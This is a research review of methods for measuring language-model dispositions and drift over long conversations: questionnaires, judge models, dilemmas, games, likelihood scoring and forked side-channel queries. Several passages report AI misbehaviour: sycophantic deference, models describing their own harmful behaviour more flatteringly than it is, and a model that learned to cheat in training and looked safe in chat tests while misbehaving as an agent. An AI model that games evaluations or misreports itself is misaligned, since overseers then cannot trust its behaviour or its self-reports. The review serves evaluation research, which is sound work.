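Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared the 44-item Big Five Inventory with questions about one intended behaviour. For example, the model rates itself as "someone who is cautious" on the inventory, and rates its intention to turn cards over carefully in a card game on the specific questions. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the four kinds of task that Han and colleagues had used.

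Each task had two policies, and each specific questionnaire asked about one of them. For sycophancy, the policies were using independent judgement and deferring when uncertain. For the card game, they were avoiding losses and seeking gains. The model rated its attitude, intention and so on from 1 to 7, then did the task. It was not told that a task would follow or that its behaviour should match its answers. Testing both policies under 27 combinations of settings gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. The behaviour score measured how closely the model followed the policy in the questionnaire.

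When the questionnaire and the task shared one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour far better. For the three tasks that depend on deliberate choices (honesty, sycophancy and the card game), the average correlation was 0.40, within the range for people. For the best Big Five traits, it was 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. These figures have margins of error of up to about 0.2, so the data do not firmly rule out a link as weak as the one in people.

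The 0.40 correlation is less comparable to the human figure than it seems. Studies of people correlate intention and behaviour across many individuals, while the data here came from one model at a time and pooled two opposed questionnaires. For honesty and sycophancy, the results formed two clusters, one per policy, so the correlation mostly reflects that a model followed the policy it had endorsed more strongly.

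Kocielnik and colleagues also ran a stricter check on pairs of runs with the same settings but opposite policies, testing whether a bigger gap in intention went with a bigger gap in behaviour. It did in the card game (r = 0.46) but not for sycophancy (r = −0.02). They could not apply this check properly to honesty, because its two policies, well-calibrated confidence and stable confidence, are not opposites.

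### When the questionnaire causes the behaviour

If questionnaire answers correlate with behaviour in the same conversation, both might reflect a disposition the model already had, or the model might be acting on the questionnaire because it is still in the context. To separate these explanations, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings but put the questionnaire and the task in different conversations, so the model could not draw on its earlier answers during the task.

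| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same session | Self-report with behaviour, separate sessions | Self-report, one session with the other | Behaviour, one session with the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The correlation for sycophancy disappeared in separate sessions. As the last two columns show, the models described themselves in much the same way in both kinds of session (0.59), so unstable self-reports cannot explain the loss. But their behaviour in one kind of session was uncorrelated with their behaviour in the other (−0.02), which means the questionnaire had been shaping the behaviour it appeared to predict.

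The models' behaviour changed systematically with the questionnaire, which rules out random variation in behaviour as the explanation for the near-zero correlation. The models gave in to the opposing opinion in 55% of cases with no questionnaire in the conversation, in 43% after the questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and in practically none after the one about independent judgement. Swapping one questionnaire for the other moved behaviour by 7.5 standard deviations on average, but the models' rated attitudes by only 0.9.

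Unlike these questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory does not mention the behaviour being tested, but it had a similar effect. After answering it, the models gave in only 17% of the time. In the card game, they turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 without a questionnaire. Results on the implicit association test hardly changed, so how much a questionnaire affects later behaviour depends on which behaviour is measured.

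The drop from 55% to 17% is direct evidence of contamination for one behaviour, because it is measured against not asking at all. Armstrong's earlier comparison covered only the effects of different answers. In the notation used earlier, the drop is the difference between P(· | u) and P(· | q, r, u), where q is now the whole inventory, r the model's answers and u the dilemma with the opposing view. This result does not show whether the items, the answers or just the extra text caused the change. The questionnaire also came at the very start, and its influence might weaken after thirty turns of other material.

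Suppose a researcher asks the chatbot helping with the letter, at turn 30, whether it intends to stay warm towards the user. It gives a high rating, and its next replies are warm. If she left the exchange in the transcript, the replies may be warm because of it, so they are weak evidence that the rating predicts behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for this reason. Here, that means asking the question on one copy of the conversation and observing the next replies on another.

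On the honesty task, the average correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when the self-report and the task were in separate sessions. In a separate session, the model does the task without the policy in its context, so a correlation can remain only if the self-report matches what the model does anyway, which is a better sign of a real disposition. But the correlation varied widely between models. It was 0.86 or more for Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.15 or less for seven others. Across all four tasks, only Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions.

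The negative correlations for implicit association seem to show that models produce more stereotypes when they intend to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who express a prejudice more strongly when they try to suppress it, but the scoring may explain it more simply. The models endorsed the policy of unbiased answers over that of quick, intuitive ones, then gave the same stereotyped answers whichever policy the questionnaire had named. Scoring those answers against the named policy would produce a negative correlation even if the models weren't suppressing anything. In the stricter comparison of matched runs, which used the bias score itself, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.16.

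Kocielnik and colleagues also tried personas, giving each model 30 characters such as a retired businessman and a former Olympic discus thrower. The personas made self-reports more repeatable between sessions, raising the correlation for openness from 0.01 to 0.61. But for the nine models whose self-reports had failed to predict behaviour across sessions, the self-reports still failed to predict it with personas.

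### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, dropped the human traits altogether. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times, in a new chat every time. He then looked for groups of items whose scores rose and fall together across models, and found five:

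- responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness, or caution and a readiness to refuse
- boldness, or originality and strong opinions
- verbosity, or disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers.

Each of the five groups was highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and the same five appeared when Contreras split the data in half.

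To test whether the scores matched behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests, five from each model for each request. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five qualities. Three LLM judges (language models that score other models' replies) rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated replies from its own company's models.

People and judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Noise in the ratings does not explain the low correlation. If the human ratings have reliability ρ, even a perfect predictor's correlation with them is at most √ρ on average. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, which gives a ceiling of about 0.79, but the self-reports correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself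 far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also rated itself a little below average, while people rated it far above.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Self-rated verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, out of a ceiling of about 0.56, though with 25 models the margin of error includes zero. It barely predicted how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12), so the self-rating may reflect how much of a reply readers find unnecessary.

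These results suggest that human trait words may not be the only problem. The format could also be at fault, since every item was a statement to rate on a five-point scale. When Contreras turned the same themes into short scenarios with four options, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the rated statements (r = −0.07). *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tries to avoid self-description by scoring the probability that a model assigns to different replies in realistic situations.

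### Checking one model's answers with another model's ratings

Validating a questionnaire with LLM judges alone is faster and cheaper than using human raters, but it would have been misleading for responsiveness. The models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings, which would have suggested good validity, but at only 0.18 with human ratings.

People and judges agreed fairly well on responsiveness (0.59), which makes the mismatch odd. Suppose that a single quality lay behind all three scores, and that self-reports, human ratings and judges' ratings correlated with it at a, b and c. Then

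r(self, human) = ab, r(self, judge) = ac, r(human, judge) = bc

Multiplying the last two gives abc², which cannot exceed ab because c is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is only 0.18, which suggests that self-reports and judges share something that human ratings lack.

Self-reports and judges' ratings may correlate because both reflect a common idea of a good assistant. Companies train their models towards similar ideals, so a model may describe itself in terms of the ideal, and a judge may favour replies that resemble it. Contreras tested some simpler explanations by adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks, and still found a correlation of 0.67.

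The evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) in one of several comparisons, and 25 models are too few to rule out a single shared quality. Regardless of this result, two measures that come from similar training can agree because they share a bias. Adding more judges will not reveal that bias, since they would share it too. Detecting it requires a measure with different weaknesses, such as human ratings of a sample or a count taken from the text.

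How well a judge can replace human raters also depends on the quality being rated. Agreement between judges and people was 0.63 for guardedness but only 0.25 for deference. The judges' verbosity ratings tracked word count much more closely (r = 0.87) than the human ratings did (r = 0.44). If replies grow longer during a conversation, a judge could therefore report more verbosity than a person would notice.

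### Models, questionnaires or self-knowledge

Models show stable tendencies in their behaviour, which is evidence against Han and colleagues' view that questionnaires fail to predict behaviour because models lack consistent internal states. If models lacked such states in general, no questionnaire could work, because there would be nothing to measure. The results of the implicit association test were almost identical from session to session (0.98). People and judges in Contreras's study saw the same differences in guardedness. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to carry out, and found that the models' preferences were similar. Sycophancy was much less stable, but it varied systematically with the context, as expected of a personality state rather than a trait.

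Better questions improve the prediction of behaviour but don't make it reliable. Kocielnik and colleagues blame the questionnaire for the mismatch between answers and behaviour, and recommend asking about specific behaviours instead of broad traits. Their specific questions did clearly better in a shared session, but some of that advantage came from naming a policy, which the models then followed. In separate sessions, the advantage disappeared for sycophancy. Contreras's items were about chatbots' own habits and still failed to predict behaviour for four of five qualities.

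A third explanation is that models have dispositions but cannot report them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine existing evaluations and 12 model versions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a behaviour in various situations, and compared the predictions with its actual rates. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model dropped a correct answer after the user objected, for each subject in a multiple-choice exam.

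Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did (r = 0.04) when the models saw only a description of the situation. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted it better (0.35). Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models put their own rates 0.15 lower than those of a generic AI agent. The frontier models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones.

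In some evaluations, models behaved nearly alike, which could explain weak self-prediction because there was little specific to each model to predict. On exam questions, models mostly did badly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model. But in tests of how well AI agents follow a company's rules, that share reached about 97%, and self-prediction was still weak. Self-prediction is harder in the agent tests, though, because a model has to predict a long interaction from its opening.

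Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

This third explanation fits the evidence best, with some exceptions. Self-reports remained linked to behaviour across sessions in Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick descriptions of their typical behaviour for 23 habits, and their choices partly matched what they did in everyday tasks. A researcher who wants to use self-reports therefore has to check them against the particular behaviour in the particular model, using separate sessions.

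None of these experiments placed the questions at the end of a long conversation, where the model could base its answers on its own recent replies. Even there, its answers might still come mainly from a general idea of how AI assistants behave, which thirty turns about a family quarrel would not alter. The model could then keep rating itself as cheerful while its replies became subdued, and the steady ratings would wrongly suggest that its manner had not changed.

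## Behavioural tests as a measure of disposition

A behavioural test scores what a model does when given a task. The score does not depend on the model's self-descriptions, which have predicted behaviour poorly. Researchers have used personal dilemmas, games with money, and inkblots. They have also calculated how likely a model is to write a reply prepared in advance.

### Scenarios with two courses of action

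A situational judgement test describes a situation and asks for a response, which is either chosen from a list (a closed test) or written by the respondent (an open test). *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) gives an open example in which children are throwing rocks at a small dog that is tied up, and the respondent has to say what they would do.

The largest study of this kind is Google's *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote these as tendencies in giving advice, because people often want advice from chatbots. For example, a statement about putting yourself in another person's shoes when you are upset became a recommendation that upset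 people do so. They dropped statements that had no equivalent in advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, which left 155.

A Gemini model then wrote 16 scenarios per statement, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. To test the checkers, the researchers mismatched 100 statements and scenarios, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

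In one scenario, a user sees a flash sale for a dream trip to Iceland. The offer ends in five minutes, and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while all ten human raters preferred to wait. Each of the 25 models wrote 20 replies to every scenario and was told to use at most two sentences and recommend exactly one action. An LLM judge matched each reply to one of the two actions. This is easier than rating warmth, and the judge was right in all 100 cases that the researchers checked.

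Where people were evenly split, a model still tended to recommend the same action in more than 90% of its replies. The models' self-ratings were again a poor guide to their recommendations. All rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

Without the instruction to choose, most models' answers were that both options were possible, which gave the judge little to score. But the instruction suppresses hedging, which is itself a disposition and could change during a long conversation. If an assistant hedged more by turn 30, this test would not detect the change.

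People also need to check scenarios written by a model. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), a psychologist and a patrol officer rated the quality of some generated scenarios, and an LLM judge rated the same ones. Their agreement averaged about 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but on some criteria it was no better than chance.

### Games with money

In economic games, the model makes a decision that the researcher can measure, instead of giving advice. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the trust game, the money one player sends is tripled before it reaches the other, who decides how much to return. The dictator game is the clearest test of generosity, because a large offer in the ultimatum game may only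 show fear of rejection.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, play six games. They recorded the model's choice in each reply and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the reply's altruism from 0 to 100. They also projected the model's activations onto a direction for altruism, which they had built from contrasting replies. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the ratings and the projections. Prompts that encouraged self-interest gave similar results to no prompt.

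Steering towards altruism changed what the model did as well as how it wrote. Its average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 to as much as $55. But the altruism rating and the model's choices did not always change in proportion. In a game where the model had earlier cost the other player $100 and could now make amends, strong steering tripled the rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

For forgiveness, the judge's ratings and the model's behaviour moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang told the model that its partner in a trust game had previously kept everything, then steered it towards forgiveness. The model wrote more about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as highly forgiving, but it sent less money, often around $30.

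The choice is not necessarily the better measure, though, because the amount a player sends in a trust game depends partly on what they expect to get back. A player who forgives but is careful with money could still send little to someone who cheated last time. Forgiveness and caution would be easier to tell apart in a dictator game with the same history, because the recipient sends nothing back.

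These results come from one small model playing one-off games with imaginary money, and very strong steering made its replies less coherent. Still, they show that researchers measuring a personality state should specify whether they are measuring what the model writes or what it chooses.

### Stories, inkblots and unfinished sentences

A respondent can usually guess what a dilemma or a game is about. Projective tests try to prevent this by using ambiguous material, such as an inkblot, and treating the response as a sign of the respondent's personality. Their validity is disputed even for people.

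*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts three of these tests for models that can process images. The model tells stories about 8 pictures, describes 10 inkblots and completes 20 sentences, such as "I feel that my father is always". Wang and colleagues generated new pictures because Gemini recognised a classic test card and gave the usual interpretations of it.

A second model rates each story from 1 to 7 on eight qualities (including self-esteem), counts 22 features of the inkblot descriptions, and scores each sentence from 0 to 6 for signs of conflict. It then uses these numbers and its written explanations to estimate the Big Five traits or the level of depression or suicide risk.

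Some of the tested models played 15 anime characters with personality ratings from an online database, and others played simulated counselling clients with known levels of depression and suicide risk. On the Big Five, an ordinary questionnaire gave the correct level in 37% of cases, compared with 24% to 33% for the projective tests, depending on which of three models did the scoring. On depression, the questionnaire was right for 2 of the 15 clients (13%) and the projective tests for 3 to 6 (20% to 40%). Random guessing among the four possible levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the questionnaire's depression score is a low bar for comparison.

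Disguising a test's purpose did seem to help in measuring suicide risk. When Wang and colleagues told the models that they were in a confidential counselling room, 88% of the questionnaire answers that changed became healthier. The projective scores showed no consistent shift in that direction.

In the experiment most relevant to a personality state, a counselling conversation preceded the tests. A psychologist helped the client see problems differently and find support, which should lower the depression score. On a scale from 0 to 3, the questionnaire score changed by an average of 0.08. The change in the projective score depended on which model did the scoring. It was 0.80 with Qwen3-8B, 0.07 with Intern-S1-mini and zero with Phi-4-mini, although all three scored the same stories, descriptions and sentences.

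The individual scores were also unreliable. When the instructions described a job interview, the projective depression scores agreed with those under neutral instructions no better than chance, whichever model did the scoring. Wang and colleagues point to the small number of clients. With Qwen3-8B, scores shifted in a clear direction after counselling but not under the job interview instructions, so the shift after counselling may be real. But it is an average over 15 clients, and a change in one client's score after a conversation would mean little.

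### How probable a ready-made reply is

Likelihood scoring does not require the model to write anything. The researcher prepares a reply r to a user's message s and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each of its tokens:

log P(r | s) = Σ log P(rₜ | s, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

A higher sum means the model is more likely to write exactly that reply. The researcher can compare the sums for a warm and a cool reply to the same message to see which one the model is more likely to write. The message can be about anything, so the model does not need to answer a question about itself.

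*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* applied this method to eight open models, using 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, with five prepared replies to each. 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in short questionnaires. A reply counted as agreeable if people with high agreeableness scores tended to identify with it (a correlation of at least 0.30). A model's score for a trait was the average log probability of the replies linked to that trait.

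The researchers ranked the Big Five traits within each model, once by questionnaire and once by likelihood, and did the same for ten personal values such as security and tradition. Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.77 for traits and 0.74 for values. The correlations between questionnaires and likelihood scores were only 0.11 to 0.31.

One likely reason is that the models could usually tell which trait or value a questionnaire item measured, but did little better than chance with the queries and replies. When the researchers reworded the Big Five items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers to items on the same trait became less consistent.

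Likelihood scores penalise long replies whatever their character, because every token makes the summed log-probability more negative. Averaging over tokens instead lowered the correlation with the 40-item values questionnaire from 0.31 to −0.04. The two methods disagreed under both scoring rules, but the ranking of a model's values clearly depends on which rule is used. Replies linked to the same trait were also no more alike in probability than randomly grouped replies. The models may lack a stable disposition of that kind, or differences in length and wording may hide it.

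Reply length matters less when tracking change within a conversation, because the researcher scores the same two replies each time. Suppose that in a new chat the warm reply has a log probability of −40 and the cool one −43, a difference of 3 in favour of the warm reply. At turn 30 the figures are −46 and −44, a difference of 2 in favour of the cool reply. Both replies have become less likely, perhaps because neither fits the style of the conversation so far, but the cool one is now the more likely of the two. The calculation involves no random sampling, so repeating it gives essentially the same answer. However, it requires access to token probabilities and covers only the replies that the researcher prepared.

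### Placing a test at turn 30

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the chatbot helping with the letter has begun to give more impulsive advice. The researcher adds the flash-sale dilemma as the next user message in a throwaway copy of the conversation and records the reply. The researcher also poses the dilemma in a new chat for comparison.

The dilemma replaces the woman's own next message and may itself change the state it is meant to measure. A sudden question about Iceland could end the subdued mood of the conversation, and the test would miss a change that is still affecting the letter. Ding and colleagues announced the interruption, asking the model to set the coding task aside for one brief, unrelated question. The announcement makes the question less puzzling but may encourage the model to disregard what came before.

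In Ding and colleagues' coding study, a long session would have seemed to make models worse at their work if they had been tested only on an unrelated task. The researchers asked models for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting. After a real coding session, some models broke the format more often and wrote longer replies than after filler text. But when the models continued the session's own task, the same history made their tool use more accurate, which Ding and colleagues attribute to task information still in the context.

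The researcher could instead ask, in the woman's voice, whether to send the letter tonight or sleep on it. This fits the conversation and still tests impulsiveness, but the facts of her situation also affect the answer. If her brother is moving abroad tomorrow, "send it tonight" may simply be good advice. As a control, the researcher can give a new chat a neutral summary of the same facts and ask the same question. If the two answers differ, the difference is more likely to come from the manner of the conversation than from its facts.

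*AMEL* (2026) tests the same item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns in which the model's verdicts were mostly yes or mostly no. It also tests the item with no history and after an evenly split history. The even split separates the effect of one-sided verdicts from the effect of having any history.

A hypothetical choice may also differ from a real one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This matters less for the letter, where the behaviour of interest is what the chatbot writes, than for the trip if the assistant can book it itself.

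The test also has to run under the same settings as the conversation. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Training rather than conversation caused these changes, but they show that testing under only one setting can miss a change in disposition.

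Likelihood scoring could avoid both the change of subject and the invented dilemma. When the woman asks for a closing line, the researcher can measure how likely the model is to reply with a warm line and how likely it is to reply with a cool one. The model is responding to a message it would have received anyway, so no test question changes its state. The study of eight models did not test this, as it presented every query on its own.

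None of the four main studies tested an assistant's own personality late in a dialogue. The studies of dilemmas, games and likelihood scoring did not place their tests after a long conversation. Wang and colleagues used an earlier conversation, but only to measure depression and suicide risk in simulated clients. They left personality out because they did not expect a short counselling session to change it. Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that dispositions probably persist in longer interactions, and cite *The Assistant Axis* in support. But *The Assistant Axis* found drift in therapy-like conversations, and the same drift could occur in a conversation about a family quarrel.

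### How many replies to collect

A single reply is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose that the assistant recommends the impulsive action 30% of the time in a new chat and 50% of the time at turn 30. If the researcher samples 20 replies from each, about 6 and 10 of them should be impulsive. But the standard error of the difference in rates is √(0.3 × 0.7/20 + 0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 0.15, which is not much smaller than the true difference of 0.20. About one time in eight, the researcher would see no increase from the new chat to turn 30.

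A standard formula gives the number of replies needed from each context:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30% and 50%,

n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.04 ≈ 93

The researcher therefore needs about 93 replies from the new chat and 93 from turn 30. To distinguish 30% from 40%, the researcher would need about 356 from each.

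It is better to collect one reply to each of 93 dilemmas than 93 replies to one, which would show only how the model handles that dilemma. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models mostly repeat themselves, so extra replies to the same dilemma add little. If a model makes its usual choice 91% of the time in every dilemma, and that choice is impulsive in half of them, the correlation between two replies to the same dilemma is about 0.67. Twenty such replies then give about as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.67), or about 1.5, replies to separate dilemmas. Using the same dilemmas in both contexts can reduce the number of dilemmas needed, because differences between them largely cancel out.

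Kaplan followed the same logic when he worded each question six ways but counted the six versions as one independent observation. Most of the noise in his results came from the tested model rather than the LLM judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. He also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. A researcher can make a similar comparison at turn 30 by collecting two sets of replies from identical copies of the conversation. If those sets differ from each other as much as they differ from the new chat's replies, the test has not detected drift.

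## Asking on a discarded copy of the conversation

A researcher who wants 93 replies from turn 30 can't collect them in the conversation itself, because each reply would become part of the context for the next. Instead, she asks each test question on a fork, which is a copy of the conversation up to a chosen point, and then discards the fork. These questions are called side-channel queries, and they never appear in the main conversation.

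### The procedure

In the conversation about the letter, the researcher would take these steps:

1. Save the context c after the chatbot's reply at turn 30.
2. Add a test question to a copy of c, usually after a framing line that introduces it.
3. Send the copy to the model and record the answer.
4. Delete the copy.
5. Send the woman's next message, u, with the original context c.

This works because the model carries nothing from one turn to the next except the context. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes most chat systems this way, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The model therefore samples its reply to the woman from P(· | c, u) whether or not anyone has questioned a copy, so the contamination is exactly zero, however long or upsetting the test question was. Displacement can still occur, but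 only on the copy.

Asking each question on its own copy of the conversation also prevents one answer from influencing the next. In Armstrong's pairs of yes/no questions, earlier answers influenced later ones.

Even a short exchange can have lasting effects if it stays in the conversation. Ding and colleagues inserted four messages, totaling about 78 tokens, into a long coding session. The messages reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a one-line command. When they later asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its tastes, its answers were fully assistant-like, even with 20 turns between the reminder and the question. In Claude Sonnet 5, a few messages about converting units, which had nothing to do with character, also raised the average score for assistant-like manner from 1.54 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 3.

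### What a faithful copy contains

The transcript on the user's screen is often only part of the context. The system prompt is usually hidden, and questions asked on a copy without it would measure a different character. The copy also has to go to the same version of the model with the same settings. Ding and colleagues warn that companies can update a model without changing its name, so a copy sent next month may reach a different model from the one that took part in the conversation.

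Many products compact a conversation when it approaches the maximum length the model can process. In Codex, compaction replaces earlier turns with a short summary, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. A researcher who rebuilt the context from the full transcript after compaction would put back turns that the model no longer sees.

Rebuilding a compacted conversation can also change other parts of it. In *core*, charley-oai (2026) describes a change to how Codex replays compacted history. The software removes old developer instructions, which work much like a system prompt, and inserts current ones. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, by lin-guanguo, reports that compaction in Codex can also produce encrypted content. A researcher could pass that content on with the copy but could not reconstruct it from the visible messages.

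Hidden reasoning raises the same problem. Many models reason in writing before they reply, and the user may see only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. If a product keeps the reasoning in the context for later turns, it influences the next reply, so the copy should include it. An outside researcher who has only the visible conversation can't add the missing reasoning, but the company running the product can save the model's exact input.

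Some assistants store notes about the user and load them into later conversations. The fork should load the same notes as the original, but it must not save any. Otherwise the assistant could save a note that the user asked about its mood, and load that note into a later conversation. OpenAI's Codex lets users choose whether it uses existing memories and whether it generates new ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a setting that turns automatic memory on or off.

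An assistant that can use tools may also change things outside the conversation. Anthropic warns that a fork in its software copies the conversation history but not the files. If the assistant edits a file on the fork, the file also changes for the original session, so the measurement alters that session even though its transcript stays the same. The researcher can prevent this by giving the fork its own copy of the files or by blocking its tool calls. Blocking the calls is better than deleting the tool descriptions from the prompt, because those descriptions also affect the model's reply.

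### Side questions in current products

Ordinary chat apps allow a simple version of forking. As Barry and Hines explain, editing an earlier message in ChatGPT or Claude creates a new branch of the conversation. The woman could send the mood question, read the answer, and edit the question, replacing it with the message she meant to send. The new branch would contain neither the question nor the answer, though a memory feature might still have recorded them.

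Claude Code has a command, /btw, for asking about the current session without adding to it. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the model answers from the conversation so far, has no tools, and leaves the main history unchanged. This is almost a side-channel query, but the software includes the newest 20 side exchanges with each new one until the user clears them. If a researcher asked about mood at turns 10, 20 and 30, the model would see its first two ratings while giving the third, so the measurements would not be independent.

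The corresponding command in Codex, /side, opens a temporary fork with a separate transcript. OpenAI (2026) added it in April with hidden instructions to treat the inherited conversation as reference only and to leave files alone unless the user asks for changes. These precautions are sensible for a programmer with a quick question, but the instruction about the history could weaken the conversation's influence on the model, which is what a researcher is trying to measure. OpenClaw's *BTW side questions* describes a similar feature in another assistant, which tells the model to answer only the side question and not to resume the main task.

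Deleting the copy may also take an extra step. Codex used to discard side conversations when the user closed them, but *Codex CLI v0.146 Session Orchestration* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex now saves them by default. A saved copy does not affect the original conversation unless another feature, such as memory, uses the copy.

Both programming assistants also offer ordinary forks, but even these can add text. In Claude Code, the /fork command usually adds an instruction to the copy to set up a separate working folder before changing any code. A researcher can avoid such additions by sending the saved context directly to the model, because she then controls the entire input.

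Forks need not cost much. Companies can store a model's computations for a conversation and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. While the stored computations are available, Anthropic says, a side question costs little beyond the answer itself. A researcher can therefore afford to ask dozens of questions at the same point in a conversation, but may have to pay to process the whole context again after returning the next day.

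### Forking real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding and colleagues used forks to measure how a model's manner changes over long programming sessions. They collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex for their own work. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Most were software projects, and most of the rest involved research or writing.

To compare models, the researchers chose one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, where a step is one message from the user or the assistant. They copied the session at 12 positions between steps 100 and 8,800 and gave the copies to 23 models. To compare sessions, they used all 57, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5.

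Each of the 25 test questions was asked on its own copy of the conversation. The questions covered identity ("Are you a person?"), experience ("What did you do yesterday?"), preferences, the relationship with the user, and programming ("Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?"). Asking them all at 12 positions in two kinds of context required 600 answers from each model. The main results use only the five programming questions.

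The second kind of context was the filler control. For each copy of the real session, the researchers made a "Lorem ipsum"-style conversation with the same length and turn structure, and they asked the model the same question after both.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3 without seeing which context they came from. A 3 meant a typical assistant's answer, such as saying it has no favourite language but can compare several. A 0 meant a confident personal claim with no such disclaimer.

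### Calculating the drift gap

The drift gap for a model M at step t is the average drop in score from the filler context to the real one:

Δ(t, M) = (1 / |P|) Σₚ (F̄ₚ − R̄ₚ)

P is the set of questions, and |P| is how many there are. For each question p, F̄ₚ is the average score after filler and R̄ₚ the average score after the real session. A positive gap means that the model sounded less like a standard assistant after the real session. Here is an example with invented scores for the five programming questions:

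| Question | After filler | After real session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite programming language | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ever debugged something frustrating | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Most beautiful kind of code | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tired of helping with bugs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| What it would redesign in itself | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The differences add up to 4, so the gap is 4/5 = 0.8. Half of it comes from the question about a favourite language. In the comparison of 23 models, each score came from a single answer, so a different random answer to that question could have changed the gap noticeably.

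### Which models shifted

The count of 17 models out of 23 with a gap of at least 0.30 rests on one session and five questions. With all 25 questions, the gap was smaller in 22 of the models. Neither the company that made a model nor whether it reasoned before answering predicted the size of the shift. A selection of the results, averaged over the 12 positions, shows how much models differed:

| Model | After filler | After real session | Gap |
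|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 1.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

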